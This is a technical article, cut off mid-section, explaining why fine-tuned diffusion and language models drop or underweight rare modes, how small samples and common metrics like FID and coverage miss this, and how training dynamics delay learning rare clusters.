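# How Generative Models Lose Rare Modes When Fine-Tuned on Small Datasets, and What Helps

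## Generative models, fine-tuning and rare modes

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a collection of examples to produce new ones of the same kind, such as pictures, paragraphs or weather maps. Developers usually train one on a very large general collection and then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a small set that represents what they want. The fine-tuned model tends to reproduce the common kinds of example in the small set and to produce the rare kinds too seldom, badly or not at all.

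Carrión and Norouzi (2026), in *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification*, set out to generate synthetic photographs of skin disease for training diagnostic software. They started with 656 real photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses, sorted into 65 conditions. Thirteen conditions had more than ten photographs, 27 had between two and ten, and 25 had exactly one. A condition with five photographs makes up 0.76 percent of such a set. A text-to-image model that reproduced the set's proportions would generate that condition about eight times in a thousand images, and each should show a new, plausible case rather than a copy of one of the five photographs. Carrión and Norouzi found that fine-tuning gave usable images only for conditions with about ten or more photographs. For the rarest conditions, instead of fine-tuning, they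 used software to transplant lesions from real photographs onto images of healthy skin.

A much larger fine-tuning set does not remove the problem by itself. In *CheXGenBench*, Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) compared eleven text-to-image models for chest X-rays, nine of which they had fine-tuned on 237,388 images. Image quality closely followed how often each disease appeared in the training data, with a correlation of 0.947. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. The best model scored 44.6 on healthy X-rays and 199.5 on "pleural other", a scarce catch-all class for disorders of the membrane around the lungs. FID also tends to be higher when it is calculated from few images, which may explain part of that gap.

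### Diffusion models and language models

In statistical terms, the training examples are samples from a probability distribution, and the model has to approximate that distribution well enough for its own samples to pass as new ones. Two families of model do this in quite different ways.

Diffusion models are the usual choice for images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that most later work adapts. Training takes a clean image x, picks a noise level t at random from 1 to 1,000, draws a field of random static ε, and mixes the two:

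xₜ = aₜ·x + bₜ·ε, with aₜ² + bₜ² = 1.

The factor bₜ grows with t, so that at the highest level almost nothing of the image remains. A neural network receives xₜ and t and outputs a guess of the static, ε̂. The denoising loss is the squared error of that guess, averaged over images, noise levels and draws of static:

L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖².

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower this average. Ho and colleagues also derived a version from probability theory that counts the noise levels unequally. The plain average worked better, lowering FID from 13.51 to 3.17 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. How much to count each noise level is therefore a practical choice. The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) covers several other formulations of the same idea.

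To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and lowers the noise level step by step. At each step the network predicts the noise in the current image, and the sampler removes part of it and adds a little fresh noise. The prediction divided by −bₜ is an estimate of the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noised data, so each step moves the sample toward regions where real images are dense. The sample becomes committed to one kind of image within a narrow window of noise levels, which *Weighting Schedules Govern What and When Score-Based Generative Models Learn* (2026) calls the speciation time. Text-to-image models take a prompt as an extra input, and most samplers amplify its effect with classifier-free guidance.

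Because the denoising loss is an average over examples, it splits by group. If group k makes up a share wₖ of the training set and Lₖ is the average error on that group, then

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …

A condition with five of 656 photographs has a weight of 0.0076 in this sum. If another condition makes up half the set, lowering its error by one unit reduces the loss as much as lowering the rare condition's error by about 66 units.

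Language models work on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one, appends it and repeats. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the training objective as the sum, over every token in the training texts, of the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Training maximizes this sum, which is the same as minimizing the cross-entropy loss, the negative of the sum averaged over tokens. A token given probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given 0.001 has a loss of 6.9. If 97 of 100 people answer a question with yes and three with no, the loss is lowest when the model assigns 0.97 to yes and 0.03 to no. If the training sample happens to leave out the three who said no, the loss is lowest at 1 and 0.

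Neither loss is biased against rare outcomes in principle. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the model with the lowest loss matches the distribution, including its rare outcomes. The problem comes from finite samples and imperfect fits. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how much data it takes to overcome it. They fine-tuned four small language models on answers to three large opinion surveys. For each question, they computed the probability that two independent answers from the model are the same and divided it by the same probability for human respondents. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's, and a higher ratio means they vary less.

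Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth began near 1, but fine-tuning on a small dataset raised its ratio to 2.22 on the US General Social Survey before more data brought it back down. With more than about 3,000 examples, the ratios for all four models stayed within 10 percent of 1 on all three surveys. Skobelev and colleagues also show why small samples often concentrate the answers. The measure squares each probability, so random errors raise it on average, even when they cancel out. Systematic errors can lower it, and some of the models were too varied before fine-tuning.

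Because of the same squaring, losing a rare answer barely changes the ratio. If 1 percent of people give some answer, and a model drops it and spreads its share over the others, the ratio rises by only about 2 percent. The result therefore shows that three thousand examples were enough to repair the overall spread of answers, but not that every uncommon answer survived.

### Pretraining, full fine-tuning and LoRA

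Pretraining is the first and expensive stage. *A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data* (Abdollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, was trained on 400 million images. The distribution that the pretraining data come from is called the source, and the distribution that the fine-tuned model should produce is called the target. The survey defines limited data as 50 to 5,000 training examples and few-shot learning as 1 to 50. The 656 skin photographs together count as limited data, but at least 52 of their 65 conditions are few-shot problems individually. Data are often this scarce in medicine because samples are difficult and costly to collect.

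A network trained from scratch on a few dozen pictures has to learn from them what edges, skin and lighting look like. A pretrained network can already produce these and only has to learn what is particular to the target. *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026) compares FastGAN, which is designed for training from scratch on few images, with a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on animal breeds with 20 photographs each. In the feature space of an image classifier, FastGAN's pictures formed two or three tight clusters away from the real photographs, while Stable Diffusion's pictures broadly overlapped the real ones. The average distance from a synthetic picture to the nearest real one was 14.68 for FastGAN and 8.93 for Stable Diffusion. This is rough evidence for pretraining, because the two generators also differ in architecture, and a model that merely copied its 20 photographs would get a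 perfect distance of zero.

Full fine-tuning continues the training with every weight free to move. For very large models this is expensive, and each new task needs a complete copy of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the model is identical to the pretrained one when fine-tuning begins. For a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, a rank of 4 reduces the number of trainable parameters from 151 million to 98,304.

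It is unclear whether this restriction helps or harms rare outcomes. Recall measures how much of the variety in real images the generated images cover. In the chest X-ray comparison by Dutt and colleagues, the three models adapted with LoRA had a recall between 0.008 and 0.205, while the best fully fine-tuned model had 0.614. Dutt and colleagues suspect that LoRA could not adapt the models far enough to medical images. But those three were also the largest of the fine-tuned models, with different architectures, and two older models scored below 0.1 after full fine-tuning. *Pixels Under Pressure* (2025), a comparison of fine-tuning methods on high-resolution medical images, found that LoRA reproduced key signs of disease with high visual fidelity.

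### Modes and their weights

A mode is a distinct cluster or type of outcome in a distribution, such as one disease among scans or one style of answer among texts. Theorists often write the whole distribution as a mixture,

p(x) = π₁p₁(x) + π₂p₂(x) + π₃p₃(x) + …

Here pₖ describes what examples of mode k look like, and πₖ is the mode weight, or the mode's share of the distribution. A rare mode has a small weight in the target distribution, whether or not the target sample contains it. A mode's share w of a training sample can differ from its true weight π by chance or by design. For example, the skin collection roughly balances light, medium and dark skin, so its shares may not match those of any clinic.

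What counts as a mode depends on how finely you divide the data. For example, a dataset with five photographs of a skin condition, all on light skin, has few examples of the mode "this condition" and none of the mode "this condition on dark skin".

When a fine-tuned model fails to generate a rare mode, it matters where information about that mode was available. Sometimes the target sample contains the mode but the model learns it poorly, as with the condition that has five photographs and with "pleural other". The sample may contain little information about the mode, because a single photograph shows one appearance of a disease but not how much the disease varies.

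In other cases the sample lacks the mode but the pretrained model can produce it. Suppose someone fine-tunes a face generator on ten pencil sketches, none of which shows a person with glasses. The pretrained model can draw glasses, but that ability may not survive fine-tuning or carry over to sketches. A pretrained model may also be able to produce objects that it often gets wrong. In *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) had Stable Diffusion draw 100 images for each of 1,000 object classes and checked the results with a classifier. For the quarter of classes that were rarest in the pretraining data, only about half of the images showed the right object. Without changing the model's weights, they then used a few reference photographs to search for better starting noise, and accuracy on the rare classes rose. Their explanation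 is that the model had learned these objects, but only for a small part of the possible starting noise. Some of the gain could still come from the reference photographs, because the search pulls the noise toward images that resemble them.

The hardest case is a mode missing from both the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data, such as a newly emerged disease or a storm stronger than any on record. Changing the training can't recover it from the data, so the information has to come from another source, like an expert or a physical law.

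### Four failures that look alike

A dropped mode never appears in the output. *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples* describes an example from leukemia research. Megakaryocytes, the large cells that make platelets, are sparse in real bone marrow and were absent from the synthetic images of donors' marrow. The generator was a generative adversarial network, an older type of model that trains against a second network trained to detect fakes. Its way of assembling images from patches may also have contributed to the cells' absence.

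An underweighted mode is one that the model generates correctly but too rarely. For example, a skin condition that should appear in eight of every thousand generated images might appear in only one. Users who ask for the condition by name may notice nothing wrong, but samples drawn from the whole collection will misrepresent how common it is.

A model can also reproduce a mode only as copies. The condition then appears all eight times it should, but every image is a near duplicate of one of the five training photographs. There is some evidence from chest X-rays that disease makes copying more likely. Dutt and colleagues prompted their models with 2,000 captions from the training data, drew ten images for each, and used a network trained to judge whether two X-rays come from the same patient. Depending on the model, about 10 to 25 percent of the cases produced a confident match with the original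 patient, and the risk was higher for images that showed disease than for healthy ones. These figures probably overstate how often copies occur in ordinary use, because prompting with training captions encourages copying and two X-rays can match as the same patient without being duplicates.

The remaining failure is blending, in which samples land between a rare mode and a common one. A generated lesion might have the outline of the rare condition but the color and texture of a common one, a combination that no patient has. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) defines a blended sample as one that lies on the line between two real samples, at a point where the real distribution has almost no density. Poor learning is one possible cause, but *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (Ashiq, Arora and colleagues, 2026) proves that blending can happen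 even with an exact score function. A sampler that adds no fresh noise during denoising can get stuck near the midpoint between two modes, while one that does add noise often escapes. The main proof assumes equally common modes, with an extension to unequal ones, and it concerns the choice of sampler more than the rarity of a mode.

Blending between modes can also hide the loss of a rare mode when examples are only counted by label. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) studies models that retrain repeatedly on a mixture of real data and their own output. Each round uses 128 examples, and the rare mode starts at 5 percent, or about six examples. Distorted examples of the common mode drift across the boundary into the rare category, while the true rare examples scatter away from their center. The number of examples labeled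 rare can therefore hold steady or grow, although hardly any still look typical of the rare mode.

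## What a small sample can show about rare modes

A fine-tuned model draws on the target examples and on what it learned in pretraining. A small target set often contains no examples of a rare mode, and when it contains a few, they give only a rough estimate of how common the mode is.

### The chance of missing a mode

Suppose a mode makes up a share p of the target distribution, and someone collects n independent examples. Each example misses the mode with probability 1 − p, so the whole sample misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ:

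| True share of the mode | 10 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 3% | 74% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |

Most targets have more than one rare mode. If five modes each have a 1 percent share, a sample of 100 misses 1.8 of them on average and contains all five about one time in ten. To have a 95 percent chance of including a mode with share p, a sample needs about 3/p examples, which is 300 for a 1 percent mode and 3,000 for a 0.1 percent mode.

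These figures assume independent examples, but medical images often aren't independent. *M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) used 38,781 brain scan images from only 1,251 patients, with 31 neighboring slices from each. A set of 500 such images could come from as few as 17 patients. If 1 percent of patients have a certain type of tumor, 17 randomly chosen patients will include nobody with it 84 percent of the time.

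Even when a small sample contains a rare mode, it gives only a rough estimate of the mode's share. If a mode appears three times in 100 examples, the estimate is 3 percent, but the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.5 percent. A mode with a true share of 0.6 percent would appear three or more times in 2.5 percent of such samples, and one with a true share of 8.5 percent would appear three or fewer times equally often.

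When a small sample contains no examples of a rare mode, no fine-tuning method can tell from the sample alone whether the target distribution has that mode. Suppose a mode makes up 1 percent of the target distribution, and a second distribution is identical except that it lacks the mode. 37 percent of samples of 100 examples from the target will miss the mode, and nothing distinguishes these from samples of the second distribution. A method that uses only the sample has to treat both cases the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them. The missing information has to come from the source model or from outside information, such as a published estimate of how common a disease is.

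### Estimating the unseen share

A sample gives a clue to its missing mass, which is the total probability of everything absent from it. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good studied this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of types that appear exactly once, divided by the sample size n. This works because, if we set one example aside and treat it as the next to arrive, its type is new to the remaining examples only if it appeared exactly once in the full sample.

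In the collection of 656 skin photographs, 25 conditions had exactly one photograph. If the photographs were a random sample of patients, we would estimate that 25/656, or about 3.8 percent, of new patients have a condition the collection lacks. The photographs aren't a random sample, so the number is only an illustration.

The estimate is also imprecise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. The typical error can therefore be about 8 percentage points with 100 examples and 3 points with 656, nearly as large as the 3.8 percent estimate. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate the missing mass to within a fixed percentage of its true value for every distribution. Good-Turing does achieve this when the shares of the types fall off slowly, roughly as a power law, but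 it can fail when they fall off geometrically. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, 2018) shows that Good-Turing's rate can hardly be improved when the shares fall slowly. A precise estimate therefore depends on an assumption about the tail, the part of the distribution least represented in the sample. Because the estimate is only a total, it can't show whether the missing 3.8 percent is one condition or forty, or what any of them looks like.

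### What pretraining can contribute

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Diffusion Models Escape the Curse of Dimensionality*, analyzed how much pretraining a diffusion model reduces the need for target data. They assume that a short list of d hidden numbers, Z, determines each image. A source image is AₛZ and a target image is AₜZ, where the matrices Aₛ and Aₜ differ but Z has the same distribution in both. For example, Z might describe a face, while the matrix determines whether it appears as a photograph or a pencil sketch. The score then splits into a part that depends on the distribution of Z and a part that depends on the matrix. The model can learn the first part from source images, and fine-tuning freezes it and learns only the new matrix.

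With nₛ source examples and nₜ target examples, the error is at most of the order

nₛ^(−2/d) + nₜ^(−1/2),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Without the pretrained model it would be nₜ^(−2/d). For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimate of d is 43. Halving an error that shrinks as n^(−2/43) takes about three million times as much data, while halving one that shrinks as n^(−1/2) takes four times as much. By this calculation, five to eight target images are enough on five standard datasets for the fine-tuned model to match the accuracy of the pretrained one. But matching is a relative standard. ImageNet needs only five images partly because the theory gives the pretrained model itself a large error there.

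If modes are clusters in Z, the assumption about Z implies that each mode has the same weight in the target as in the source. For example, if 8 percent of the photographed faces wear glasses, so do 8 percent of the sketched ones. The theory therefore assumes that the pretrained model already has the right mode weights, and doesn't show that a few examples can reveal them. But a hospital's mix of diseases can be quite different from the mix in a pretraining set, and a mode that the source lacks isn't represented in Z.

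Yang and colleagues also pretrained a model on 6,400 celebrity faces, none of them bald, and fine-tuned it on ten bald ones. Fine-tuning only the encoder and decoder layers produced new bald faces, while fine-tuning all the weights reproduced the ten target images with slight changes in brightness and angle. This is good evidence for fine-tuning a small part of the network. But all ten target images showed bald faces, so the experiment did not test a mode that appears in only one example out of a hundred.

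Their error measure would also barely change if a rare mode almost disappeared. It is the squared error of the score, averaged over the target distribution and over noise levels. For well-separated modes, the total over noise levels is about twice the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If a model is perfect except that it generates a 1 percent mode half as often as it should, this total is about 0.004. Halving the weight of a mode that makes up half the distribution gives 0.29, about 74 times as much. Cutting the rare mode to a hundredth of its proper weight still gives only 0.07, and each further tenfold cut adds less than 0.05. The theoretical bound can't rule out errors this small, because its target term has a coefficient of about 20 million times d³. The bound shows how quickly the error shrinks, but it is too loose to show how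 large the error is.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion outside generative modeling in *LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization*. They studied business decisions about thousands of products with few sales records each, using a network pretrained on synthetic data. They divide the network's error into parts caused by the mismatch between the pretraining data and reality, the small amount of fine-tuning data, and the limits of the network itself. In their simulations, fine-tuning added little when the synthetic data were accurate but was indispensable when they weren't. For a rare mode, pretraining can give the wrong weight while the fine-tuning data contain too few examples to correct it.

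### How the measures work

Researchers judge a fine-tuned model by comparing generated examples with real ones. For images, they use a pretrained network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. All distances below are between these lists, and the choice of network matters. When Nishankar and colleagues tried to tell real brain scans from generated ones, a network trained on radiology images scored 0.819, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network used to compute FID, which was trained on everyday photographs, scored 0.555.

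FID summarizes each set by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. With 1 for the real set and 2 for the generated set,

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

A rare mode has little influence on the mean and covariance that FID compares. Suppose a 1 percent mode lies five standard deviations away from the common images in one direction. Dropping it raises FID about as much as shifting every image by an eighth of a standard deviation in that direction. If the same fine-tuning run makes the common images a little more realistic, the overall FID can improve even though the rare mode has disappeared. Per-class FID compares the real and generated images of one class. It reveals when a class is badly drawn but not when the model generates it too rarely, because the evaluator decides how many images of each class to generate.

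Precision and recall compare individual examples rather than averages. They draw a sphere around each example that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbor in the same set, real or generated. Precision is the share of generated examples that fall inside at least one real example's sphere, and recall is the share of real examples that fall inside at least one generated example's sphere. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) showed that a few unrealistic generated images can inflate recall, because outliers have very large spheres. It proposed density and coverage as replacements, which use only the real examples' spheres. Density is the average number of real spheres that contain a generated example, divided by k. Coverage is the share of real spheres that contain at least one generated example. If both sets are large, equal in size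 and from the same distribution, the expected coverage is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 97 percent for k = 5.

Naeem and colleagues tested recall and coverage on artificial data with ten modes, shrinking nine of them together. Recall did not fall until the remaining mode held 90 percent of the samples, while coverage fell gradually. When Nishankar and colleagues deleted 80 percent of their generated scans, coverage fell from 0.384 to 0.152, but recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308 because the remaining scans were farther apart and so had larger spheres. They describe this as a test of mode dropping, but they deleted scans at random, which thins out every mode equally.

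Coverage can still miss the partial loss of a rare mode, because one generated example inside a sphere counts as much as fifty. By the same reasoning as in the formula above, a mode with *a* real examples and *b* generated ones has an expected coverage of about 1 − (*a*/(*a* + *b*))⁵ for k = 5. Generating the mode half as often as it should lowers its coverage from 97 to 87 percent. If the mode has a 1 percent share, overall coverage falls by only a tenth of a percentage point.

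A mode with very few real examples can even count as covered after the model has dropped it. Suppose the real set has three images of a disease and k is 5. Each has only two neighbors from its own mode, so the sphere reaching its fifth-nearest neighbor extends into a common mode. With equal numbers of real and generated images, the chance that at least one generated image from the common mode falls inside that sphere, making the disease image count as covered, is about seven in eight.

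*CADMA* (2026) addresses the counting problem by pairing each real example with at most one generated example inside its sphere. It reports the share of real examples that have a partner and, separately, the share that coverage counts even though they have no partner. A mode that the model generates half as often as it should therefore scores about 50 percent instead of 87 percent. In tests with known answers, the average error was 0.027, compared with 0.209 for ordinary coverage. *CADMA* also caps the size of the spheres, which limits the problem of modes with very few examples.

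Detecting blended modes requires a different kind of measure. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested twelve measures on simple artificial data. In one test, the real data formed two clusters and the generated data formed a single wide cluster over both. All six measures of realism, including precision and density, passed this test, but all six measures of diversity, including recall and coverage, failed it. None of the twelve could detect a large difference in one feature among many identical ones, which is a concern for rare diseases that differ from common ones in a small detail.

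### Copies, extremes and repetitive text

A nearest-neighbor test for copying measures the distance from each generated example to the closest training example and flags those below a threshold. Nishankar and colleagues set the threshold at the median distance between a real scan and its nearest real neighbor. When they replaced half of a model's output with slightly altered copies of real scans, the test flagged 50.6 percent, but it also flagged 47.8 percent of a fresh set of real scans from other patients, since about half of all real scans have a neighbor that close. The rate alone therefore can't distinguish a model that copies half the time from one that has learned the distribution perfectly. A copying check needs its own held-out reference set and calibration, as Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026) recommend in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*.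 Copying in a rare mode also has to be measured separately, because copies of a 1 percent mode add at most 1 percentage point to the overall rate.

The copies also made the model look better on other measures. Replacing half the output with copies raised coverage from 0.384 to 0.982. Copies are less likely to inflate coverage when it is computed against real examples that the model never trained on.

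For numerical outcomes such as rainfall or financial losses, a tail quantile is a value that only a small share of outcomes exceed. If the 99th percentile of daily rainfall is 80 millimeters in reality but 60 in the model's output, the model produces too few extreme values. Small samples limit this comparison too, because the largest of 100 observations reaches the true 99.9th percentile only about 10 percent of the time.

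Self-BLEU measures how similar a model's outputs are to each other. BLEU scores the overlap of short word sequences between a text and a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each output using the model's other outputs as references, then averages the results, so a higher value means more repetition across outputs. Because the calculation uses no real text, the score needs to be compared with the Self-BLEU of human writing. The average hardly changes when a model loses a style that one text in a hundred uses.

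The table sets out how each measure responds to the four failures.

| Measure | Dropped rare mode | Underweighted rare mode | Only copies | Blended samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall FID | Hardly reacts | Hardly reacts | Can improve | Reacts if there are many |
| FID per class | Detects it, given enough real images | Misses it | Can improve | Can detect it |
| Precision, density | Miss it | Miss it | Can improve | Detect it |
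| Recall | Often misses it | Mostly misses it | Can improve | Often misses it |
| Coverage | Detects it, given enough real examples | Mostly misses it | Can improve | Often misses it |
| Nearest-neighbor test | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it, given a held-out reference | Misses it |
| Tail quantiles | Detect missing extremes | Detect it for extremes | Miss it | Depends on the values |
| Self-BLEU | Hardly reacts | Hardly reacts | Reacts only if copies recur | Misses it |

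FID and coverage can also diverge in real models. Nishankar and colleagues fine-tuned an existing diffusion model of celebrity faces on the brain scans. Its images were hard to tell from real scans by eye, and it had the best FID of the three scan generators they compared, but it covered only 38 percent of the real scans, compared with 97 percent for scans from other patients. In *Learning the Target Priors Before Image Translation*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned radar images into ordinary satellite photographs with a generator pretrained on unpaired images. Enlarging the pretraining set from 50,000 to a million images lowered FID from 29.7 to 19.0, but coverage stayed near 8 percent. Including images from the target collection while keeping the set the same size raised coverage from 7 to 37 percent, while FID fell only from 28.2 to 26.8. The coverage figures describe the pretrained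 generator and the FID figures the finished translations, so they are only loosely comparable.

Averages hide rare outcomes in other fields as well. *MMCM* (2025) studies forecasts of human movement, where several futures are plausible. Removing the rare futures from otherwise perfect predictions made two common error metrics only slightly worse.

### Small held-out sets

A small held-out set has the same gaps as a small training set, which affects every measure that compares generated examples with real ones. Nishankar and colleagues computed FID for the same model and real data with different numbers of images, and got 169.5 with 25 images and 67.3 with 500. A per-class FID of 170 for a rare disease and 67 for a common one may therefore reflect only the difference in the number of images. Kernel distances, which compare the similarity of examples within each set with their similarity across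 the sets, don't have this bias. The one Nishankar and colleagues used stayed between 0.072 and 0.075, but at 25 images it varied more from one draw to the next than FID did.

Kernel distances also miss rare modes. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski compared pairs of samples with 780 examples each. In one experiment, they removed half of the largest of ten clusters from one sample and corrected for the shift in the average. Two standard kernel tests detected the loss in at most 8 percent of runs on music and audio, and a test with FID's formula detected it in 5 to 45 percent. In another experiment, they displaced 2 percent of the points in a set of folk tunes, and none of their tests detected the change in more than 2 of 20 runs. The tests had a 5 percent false alarm rate, so one detection in 20 runs would be expected by chance.

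Language models are usually scored by perplexity, which is computed from the probabilities the model assigns to held-out text. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, prove that no fixed number of held-out examples is enough to rank every pair of models by KL divergence, even approximately. The ranking can depend on a rare event that a model gives almost no probability and that doesn't appear in the held-out set. Bounded tests, which give every example a score between 0 and 1, are more reliable, partly because rare modes can't affect them much. A mode with a 1 percent share can change the average score by at most 0.01.

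If the skin photographs are split into a training set and a test set, a condition with five photographs might have four for training and one for testing, and the 25 conditions with a single photograph can't appear in both sets. Generating 100,000 images lets a researcher measure very precisely how often the model produces a condition, but if only three of 100 real patients have it, the real data are compatible with both a model that produces it 0.7 percent of the time and one that produces it 8 percent of the time. Deliberately collecting more photographs of the rare condition makes it possible to check whether the model draws it well, but provides no evidence about how common it is, because the collector chose how many to include.

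## Why training learns frequent modes first

Training lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step the computer calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly the opposite way. Because the loss splits into groups weighted by their shares of the training set, so does the gradient:

∇L = w₁∇L₁ + w₂∇L₂ + w₃∇L₃ + …

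If examples of every kind have gradients of about the same size, a group's share of the total gradient is about equal to its share of the data. Developers usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch at each step. With batches of eight from the 656 skin photographs, 94 percent of steps include none of the five photographs of a rare condition.

In the simplest case, each group has its own weights and its own squared error. The error of group k then shrinks exponentially,

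Lₖ(τ) = Lₖ(0)·e^(−c·wₖ·τ),

where τ counts training steps and c depends on the learning rate. To cut its error by the same factor, a group with a 1 percent share needs 50 times as many steps as a group with a 50 percent share.

In a real network the groups share weights, which can help or hurt the rare ones. A model that learns edges and textures from common examples also draws rare examples better. But common examples can change the weights in ways that make the model worse on rare ones. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) trained a classifier on four kinds of handwritten digit, two common and two rare. The loss on the common digits dropped quickly, while the loss on the rare digits at first went up. Accuracy on the rare digits began to improve only after about 100 steps. A classifier has to divide its probability among a few labels, so common examples may hurt rare ones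 more there than in an image generator.

The gradient shares also change during training. Suppose a rare group starts with 5 percent of the total gradient, and the gradient of a typical common example then falls to a hundredth of its starting size while the rare examples' gradients do not shrink. The rare group then supplies 84 percent of the total. A model trained for long enough will therefore learn the rare group.

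### One mode at a time

In *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models*, Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) measured how long that takes in flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training mixes an example with noise along a straight line, and the network learns the velocity that leads from the noise to the example. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity.

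One experiment used a network simple enough to solve exactly, a product of two matrices that moves clusters of points to target positions. The three clusters held 90, 9 and 1 percent of the points. The loss fell in sudden drops separated by long flat stretches as the network learned the largest cluster, then the middle one, then the smallest. Both matrices start near zero, and each new direction in their product grows in proportion to its current size, so it stays negligible for a long time and then rises quickly. Growth is faster for clusters with larger shares.

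Each cluster needs two such directions. Their growth rates are proportional to

σ² + 0.82·wR² and σ² + 0.18·wR²,

where w is the cluster's share, R its distance from the origin and σ the spread within each cluster. If wR² is much larger than σ², the learning time is inversely proportional to the share, and the second direction takes about 4.5 times as long as the first. With only the first direction in place, the network moves the cluster's center part of the way, to an overlap of 0.79 with its target. A rare cluster can therefore spend most of the training run half learned. The σ² term also limits the delay. Once wR² is well below σ², making the cluster even rarer hardly slows learning, because the spread within all the clusters supplies some gradient in every direction.

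This network can only move clusters that already exist, but a real generator has to split one cloud of noise into several modes. Brandon and colleagues therefore trained a small nonlinear network to turn noise into three clusters. They varied the smallest cluster's share from 4 to 16 percent and recorded the first training step at which any generated sample landed close to that cluster. The number of steps scaled as the share to the power −0.72, so a cluster with a 4 percent share took 2.7 times as long to appear as one with a 16 percent share.

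Suppose the 16 percent cluster appears after 1,000 steps. The 4 percent cluster then appears after about 2,700 steps and, if the power law holds outside the measured range, the 1 percent cluster appears after about 7,400. If training stops at 5,000 steps, the 1 percent cluster is missing from the output. This looks like mode collapse, but the cluster would have appeared with more training.

They found a similar pattern in images of two kinds of handwritten digit. They gave one digit's loss a weight between 0.1 and 0.5, which has the same effect on average as changing its share, and measured how long that loss took to fall. The exponent was −0.749, so a digit with a 10 percent share took about 3.3 times as long as one with a 50 percent share. The cluster experiment used Adam, an optimizer that rescales the gradient for each weight, and the digit experiment used plain gradient descent. Since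 the exponents are so close, the optimizer probably doesn't explain why both networks learned faster than the linear theory predicts. Features that the modes share are a more likely reason.

Both measures are lenient. The first sample near a cluster shows that the network can generate that cluster, but it may still do so much too rarely. The networks were also very small, and the lowest share in either experiment was 4 percent, which is higher than the shares of most rare modes in the skin collection.

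Brandon and colleagues also produced a permanent collapse, rather than a delay, by training linear models to minimize the reverse KL divergence. This objective is used when there is a formula for the target density instead of examples. Some of these models settled on solutions that sent two starting clusters to the same target cluster and left another target cluster empty, even though all the clusters were equally common. Linear flow matching with equally common clusters never collapsed, however many clusters the target had. So more training should in principle recover a rare mode that a flow-matching model lacks, but with a small target set, the model may begin to memorize its examples first.

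### Speciation time

A diffusion model learns different things at different noise levels, which the argument from gradient shares ignores. *Weighting Schedules Govern What and When Score-Based Generative Models Learn* analyzes this for a target with two modes in d dimensions, centered at μ and −μ. The mode at μ has share ω. The squared length of μ is d, so the modes differ by about the same amount in every pixel.

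To judge which mode a noised image aₜ·x + bₜ·ε came from, we can measure how well it lines up with μ, combining the evidence from all d pixels. The mode contributes +aₜ√d or −aₜ√d to this measurement. The random part has variance Γ = aₜ²σ² + bₜ², where σ is the spread within a mode. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

Λ = aₜ²d / Γ.

The two noised modes overlap in a single cloud when Λ is far below 1 and are clearly separate when Λ is far above 1. The speciation time is the noise level at which Λ = 1. Λ rises as the sampler removes noise, and the sample settles on one mode's side while Λ is near 1.

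For large d, speciation happens when aₜ/bₜ is about 1/√d. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the picture is then 1/28 as strong as the noise, and a person would probably see only noise. Modes that differ in only a few pixels have a smaller μ and separate at a lower noise level.

### Where the model learns mode weights

The exact score for this two-mode target is

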